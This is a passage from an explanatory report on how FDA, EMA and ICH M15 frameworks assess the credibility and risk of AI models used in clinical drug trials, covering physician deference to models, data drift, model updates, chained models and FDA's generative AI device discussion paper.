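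The required evidence would differ most for covariate adjustment. Under FDA's draft or M15, a sponsor could argue that a short description of the model, proof that it was frozen in advance, and a test on data from an older trial are enough. Read literally, EMA's paper also calls for a prospective test and a reason to prefer a black box to a simpler model. The prospective test is hard to justify, since a model that predicts poorly does not bias the trial's result.

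A model-based control needs strong evidence under all three texts. EMA's request for new data is especially useful because only data from recent patients can show whether diagnosis or care has changed since the developers collected their records. Under M15's model impact rating, the sponsor would also have to explain why it is departing from the usual randomised design.

Other differences are only in wording. FDA's "decision consequence" is the same as M15's "consequence of wrong decision". A sponsor can reuse most of its credibility assessment plan as a model analysis plan, but should add a description of the model and its training data to the context of use, where M15 places them.

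EMA's paper uses "validation" in the machine-learning sense, while M15 uses it in the engineering sense. They also use "impact" differently, which is easier to miss. Adjusting a pivotal trial's analysis for a prognostic score has high regulatory impact in EMA's sense, because it affects the main result, but low model impact in M15's sense, because regulators already accept the method.

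## When the actual use departs from the stated context

A sponsor rates the risk of an AI model's stated use. If staff use the model differently, or if the model or the patients change, the rating may no longer apply to the trial, even if everyone follows the protocol.

### The reviewer defers to the model

Suppose the sponsor of Drug A lets the study physician examine each participant and keep anyone in hospital, and so rates the model's influence as medium instead of high. The sponsor is assuming that the physician will catch some of the model's mistakes. In the invented figures, 3 of the 300 participants the model labels low risk will have the reaction. A physician who sees 50 of the 300 has about a 60 percent chance of encountering none of those 3, and may conclude that agreeing with the model is safe. If the physician approves every discharge, there is no check on the model, and its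 influence is as high as in FDA's original example.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested this kind of deference in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). They ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from the language model GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. That group scored about 73 percent on diagnostic accuracy, compared with about 85 percent for the group with unaltered recommendations.

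The model is now old, but this matters little because the researchers chose the errors. The trial's small size matters more, as does the lack of risk to real patients, which may have made the physicians less careful. However, half of the cases contained an error, so the physicians had more reason to become suspicious than a physician who sees an error in one case out of a hundred.

A reviewer's skill may also decline. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres began using AI for some examinations. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from about 28 to 22 percent. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the fall. But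 in a three-year trial, the reviewers could be a weaker safeguard at the end than when the sponsor tested them together with the model.

During the trial, a sponsor can check whether physicians are deferring to the model. For a random sample of participants, physicians could record their own decision before they see the model's output. Suppose they would initially keep 30 of every 100 "low-risk" participants in hospital, but keep only 2 after seeing the label. The label is then changing most of their cautious decisions, and the sponsor should rate the model's influence as high. Counting how often physicians overrule the model is not enough to detect deference, because they would also rarely overrule an excellent model.

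### The sites or patients differ from the test data

Data drift, FDA's term for a difference between new inputs and the training data, can begin on the first day at a new site. Suppose a new hospital joins the Drug A trial and measures liver enzymes with an analyser that reads slightly low. The model then predicts slightly lower risks for everyone there. The stated context of use is still accurate, including its 2 percent threshold, but at this hospital the threshold works more like 3 percent. Some participants therefore go home who would have stayed in hospital elsewhere.

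Waiting for extra reactions is a poor way to find the problem. Suppose the reaction rate among participants sent home should be 1 percent but is 2 percent at the new hospital. If the sponsor investigates only when at least 4 of 100 discharged participants have reactions, it has about a 14 percent chance of noticing. A lower threshold would catch more real problems but also cause more false alarms.

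The sponsor can notice a problem earlier by monitoring the model's inputs and outputs, without waiting for participants to fall ill. In the invented figures, the model labels 60 percent of participants low risk. If it labels 75 of the first 100 at the new hospital low risk, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The patients there may be healthier, so the sponsor should send some blood samples to both laboratories and compare the results. Until it knows the cause, it can keep everyone at that hospital under observation.

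Commenters disagree about who should do this monitoring for medical devices. MedTech Dive reported that FDA received more than 100 comments on how to monitor AI devices in use. Patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups said reporting was the manufacturers' job, and device companies opposed new requirements. Responsibility is clearer in a drug trial, because the sponsor is responsible for the trial even if a vendor supplies the model.

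### Someone updates the model

FDA's draft has a short section on life cycle maintenance, which means managing changes to a model, deliberate or not, so that it remains fit for its context of use. The sponsor plans which performance measures to monitor, how often to check them, and which results should trigger a new test. Oversight should be closer when model risk is higher.

When a model changes, the sponsor considers the model risk and how much the performance has changed. Depending on these two factors, the sponsor may have to repeat some steps of the credibility assessment plan, including retraining and retesting the model. If the change affects performance, the sponsor should also report it to FDA as the regulations require.

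FDA wrote this section mainly with manufacturing in mind. The agency explains that when AI supports a regulatory decision, reviewers typically assess it on locked data from one point in time, whereas a model in a factory may run for years. A manufacturer can agree with FDA in advance on which changes it may make without a prior submission. FDA acknowledges in a footnote that maintenance may matter in other phases too, but gives no example from a clinical trial.

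Nor does FDA match particular changes to particular steps. Applying its definitions to Drug A suggests something like this:

| Change | Where to restart | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Developers fix a display error and every output stays the same | Nowhere, but record the change | The performance is the same |
| Developers retrain the model on newer records | Step 4, the credibility assessment plan | The old test results describe the old version |
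| The sponsor raises the threshold from 2 to 5 percent | Step 2, the context of use | "Low risk" has a new meaning |
| The physician stops examining participants | Step 2, the context of use | The decision now rests on the model alone |
| The sponsor uses the predictions to choose doses | Step 1, the question of interest | A wrong answer has different consequences |

A new version of the model may rank participants better but give everyone a lower predicted risk, so that more of them fall below the 2 percent threshold and are sent home. The sponsor can check for this by running both versions on the same stored records and examining every participant whose label changes.

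In the dementia trial, the effect of an update depends on how the trial uses the model. If the statisticians only adjust for the prognostic score, they can calculate every participant's score with the original version and ignore the update. If predictions replace the control group, a new version could change the estimated benefit directly, and a sponsor that chose a version after seeing the results would have a second chance to succeed. EMA prevents that choice by requiring sponsors to freeze models before a pivotal trial's results are known.

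### Another trial reuses the model

A sponsor that has spent a year testing a model will want to use it again. Some of that work will still apply, such as the description of the architecture and the checks on the code. But the sponsor has to ask again whether the test data resemble the new participants and whether the other evidence considered alongside the model's output is still available.

The Drug A model shows how a good result in one trial may not hold in another. In the first trial, 5 percent of participants have the reaction. The model flags 88 percent of them and correctly clears about 63 percent of the others, and the reaction rate among those it clears is 1 percent. If the sponsor reused the model in a trial of people with kidney disease, 15 percent of whom will have the reaction, the rate would be higher even if the model flagged and cleared the same percentages as before. It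 would clear about 275 of 500 participants to go home, and 9 of them would have the reaction. That is a rate of 3.3 percent, more than three times the limit that the sponsor and FDA agreed on.

A reviewer should therefore ask what an earlier acceptance covered. The drug-industry group PhRMA made a similar point about a proposed FDA pilot programme when it suggested that FDA judge an AI tool's maturity partly by whether anyone had already assessed it "for the proposed context of use" (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*). An assessment for another use would count for less. Qualification is the main way to avoid starting the assessment again.

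### Several models feed one decision

Splitting a decision among several models makes each model's influence look small. It can also hide errors, because one model may use another's incorrect output as if it were correct.

Suppose a language model reads the medical records of the 500 Drug A participants and lists their medicines, and the risk model uses the list. A certain second medicine makes the reaction much more likely. Sixty participants take it, and the language model misses it in 6 of them, so it is right about this medicine for 494 of 500 people, or 98.8 percent. The risk model does well when the sponsor tests it on lists that staff have checked by hand. But in the trial it uses the language model's lists, which omit the medicine for those 6 people, so it gives them a low risk even though they are among the people most likely to react.

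A sponsor can also use each of two models to justify a low rating for the other. The sponsor might say that the risk model has little influence because a second model reviews its output, and that the second model has little influence because it only reviews the first. But both models may miss the same participants if the developers trained them on the same records.

The sponsor can avoid both problems by writing one context of use for the whole decision and testing the chain from the original medical record to the discharge. The sponsor should still test the parts separately, because the result for the whole chain doesn't show which part to repair.

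### One language model, many contexts of use

These problems are more likely with general-purpose language models, because one model can do many jobs in the same trial. It can compare patients' records with the entry criteria, assign standard terms to side effects that investigators described in their own words, and copy results from hospital notes into the trial's database.

A mistake has different consequences in each job. A mistake in coding adverse events, for example, can hide a side effect even if each code looks reasonable. Suppose 12 people faint in the treated group and 4 in the control group. If the system codes every case as fainting, a safety reviewer compares 12 with 4. If it spreads the cases evenly across "fainting", "dizziness", "fall" and "low blood pressure", the reviewer sees four separate lines of 3 against 1, none of which looks alarming.

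Screening has some of the best evidence. In *Manual vs AI-Assisted Prescreening for Trial Eligibility Using Large Language Models*, Unlu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 4,476 patients in one American hospital system to be screened for a heart failure trial by staff alone or by staff using a tool built on a language model. Staff found about 20 percent of patients eligible with the tool and 13 percent without it, and the trial enrolled 35 and 19 patients respectively. In an earlier test with GPT-4, the tool identified 92 percent of eligible patients and correctly excluded 94 percent of the others, compared with 90 and 84 percent for staff.

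These are good results for a use in which staff can check the suggestions. They don't show how well the same language model would code side effects, or whether the patients it missed differed from those it found. Much stronger models have since appeared, so the tool might do better with one of them. But a sponsor that replaces the language model can't assume the old figures still apply.

Parts of the system other than the language model can also change. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* lists several, including the prompts, the way the system retrieves documents, the guardrails and the user interface. A sponsor that records only the name of the language model therefore has an incomplete record of the system it tested.

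### What the supplier knows and the sponsor doesn't

A sponsor that licenses a commercial language model may be unable to tell FDA what the model was trained on, because the supplier may not disclose it. This also makes it hard to show that the test data are independent of the training data. If the sponsor tests the model on published reports from an old trial, the training data may have included the same reports. It is safer to test the model on private records created after it was finished.

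The supplier may also change the model during the trial. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get AI devices authorised, recommends asking the supplier to keep a fixed version available and to announce changes (*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, 2026). In 2024, it asked FDA whether repeating a performance test every night would be enough to detect unannounced changes.

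If an update changes 2 percent of the system's answers, a nightly test on 200 stored records has about a 98 percent chance of including at least one changed answer. But language models can give different answers to the same input even without an update, so the sponsor first has to measure how many answers normally change from one night to the next, and then look for an unusual increase. Even then, the test can only reveal changes that affect the stored records. If all 200 records are typed, for example, the test will miss an update that makes the system worse at reading handwritten notes.

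### Assessing the use or the system

FDA has begun to consider this problem for medical devices. On 18 August 2026, FDA (2026) announced a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on devices that use generative AI, which produces text or other content. The paper is not guidance, proposes no change in policy and does not govern drug trials, but many of the devices it concerns depend on the same general-purpose language models that sponsors use.

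The two parts of the proposed risk rating are the consequence of relying on a wrong output and what the software does, which ranges from giving information, through directing someone towards an action, to acting without supervision. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) calls this framework conceptually similar to the matrix in the drug draft.

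Model influence depends on what other evidence people have, so it is not quite the same as the software's activity. According to Innolitics, FDA would look at an output's substance to judge how directive it is, so a maker could not lower the rating just by adding "talk to your doctor". A similar rule would help in drug trials, where a sponsor can lower the stated influence by naming a reviewer who in practice approves everything.

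The discussion paper supports assessing each use. As quoted by Innolitics, it says FDA would evaluate the final device "and not the foundation model standing alone". A foundation model is a general-purpose model on which others build products. A sponsor could not tell from a high score on medical questions whether the system codes fainting consistently, or whether the trial's staff notice its mistakes.

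FDA also proposes a more general examination, modelled on how doctors qualify. The maker would first test the device on up to ten elements, such as clinical knowledge, recognising emergencies, staying within its purpose and giving reliable answers when the wording changes. The maker would then confirm the device's performance under realistic conditions, for example by running it in a hospital without showing staff its output. MedTech Dive reported that one reason for the general tests is that generative devices may accept too many different inputs to test them all.

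The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include makers of devices and foundation models, objected to broad claims of "competency". It asked FDA to test the specific tasks a device is meant to perform and to identify where the device is unreliable. This is largely the logic of the context of use, and it seems right for a narrow job such as coding side effects. It works less well for a system that answers open questions, because nobody can list every task in advance.

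A stronger reason to assess the general system as well is that one fault can affect many trials at once. Suppose 20 sponsors use the same language model to code side effects, and each rates the risk as low because staff check a sample of the codes. If the supplier releases an update that miscodes fainting, the same error can enter all 20 trials in the same month. No sponsor's rating covers this risk, because each rating describes only one trial. The supplier is best placed to prevent such errors but may not know what its customers use the model for.

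FDA's proposed remedy is a voluntary file in which a supplier would give the agency confidential information about its foundation model. With the supplier's permission, device makers could refer to the file without seeing its contents. According to Innolitics, the file could cover the source of the training data, known failures in health care, and commitments to announce updates. It would not authorise the model for any use (Applied Clinical Trials, *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026), and each device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective.

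This is a sensible division of work, and a similar file would help drug sponsors. It would save many sponsors from asking the same supplier the same questions, though each use would still need its own test. The weakness is that participation is voluntary. FDA acknowledges that suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose", and a supplier whose customers mostly work outside medicine has little reason to take part.

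Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, argues that the new terms essentially describe verification and validation, and that FDA has not explained how makers should write the requirements from which they derive their acceptance criteria. Without those requirements, a maker can run many tests and still not know which results are good enough. In a drug trial, the question of interest and the context of use at least provide a starting point for writing them.

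FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device reaches the market in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, partly because it would save its customers money. Lenz notes that the device centre has suggested similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them. In trials, the idea works better where mistakes can still be corrected. Staff can correct a wrongly coded side effect before the final analysis if they keep the original report, but monitoring can't undo a fatal reaction in someone who has already gone home.

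The consultation closed on 19 October 2026, and RAPS's *GenAI* reported that it drew more than 500 comments with widely varying advice. The Chamber supported the two-part rating but wanted objective criteria and worked examples, as commenters on the drug draft had. It also warned that sharp boundaries between risk levels would encourage makers to base their designs on the boundaries instead of the risk. According to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*, some legal experts questioned FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties.

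### FDA's proposed pilot in early trials

FDA may also gather experience from drug trials. Its request for information of 29 April, *AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program* (2026), asked for views on a pilot programme. According to Hall Render's *FDA Issues RFI on AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program* (2026), the pilot would cover phase 1 and early phase 2 trials, and AI would help select patients, choose doses, monitor safety and decide earlier whether to continue. The US Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy lists the proposed measures of success, which include speed, the quality of decisions, participants' safety and the AI system's performance.

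FDA received almost 240 responses, according to Al-Faruque. PhRMA wanted the pilot to use FDA's risk-based approach and evaluate each AI tool according to its purpose. It also asked FDA to hold its own AI to the same standard, with a documented credibility assessment, control over changes, and human review before an output influences a regulatory decision. That request is fair, although FDA's reviewers could defer to a model just as physicians do.

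The biotechnology group BIO asked how FDA would distinguish AI that supports a human decision from AI that decides by itself. It also asked whether a dosing recommendation would require a change to the trial's protocol. If not, a model could in effect change the treatment while the protocol stayed the same.

BIO also asked whether "real-time" access would mean raw hospital records or data that the sponsor had already checked. The answer could determine whether a model's earlier test results still apply. A model tested on checked data may perform worse on raw records, where a missing decimal point can make a normal blood test result look dangerously high.

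The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy doubted that FDA could learn enough in the proposed three to six months. Early trials are also small. If a model makes no dangerous mistakes in a trial with 30 participants, the sponsor can rule out only error rates above about 9.5 percent. FDA could combine results from several trials, but only if the model had the same role in each and the participants were similar.

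FDA had suggested that sponsors could save time by adapting projects already under way, and Duke-Margolis asked which parts would be suitable. A sponsor that adapts an existing project may bring in a model it built for another purpose. It should then write a new context of use and rate the risk again before the pilot starts, even if this uses some of the time it hoped to save.
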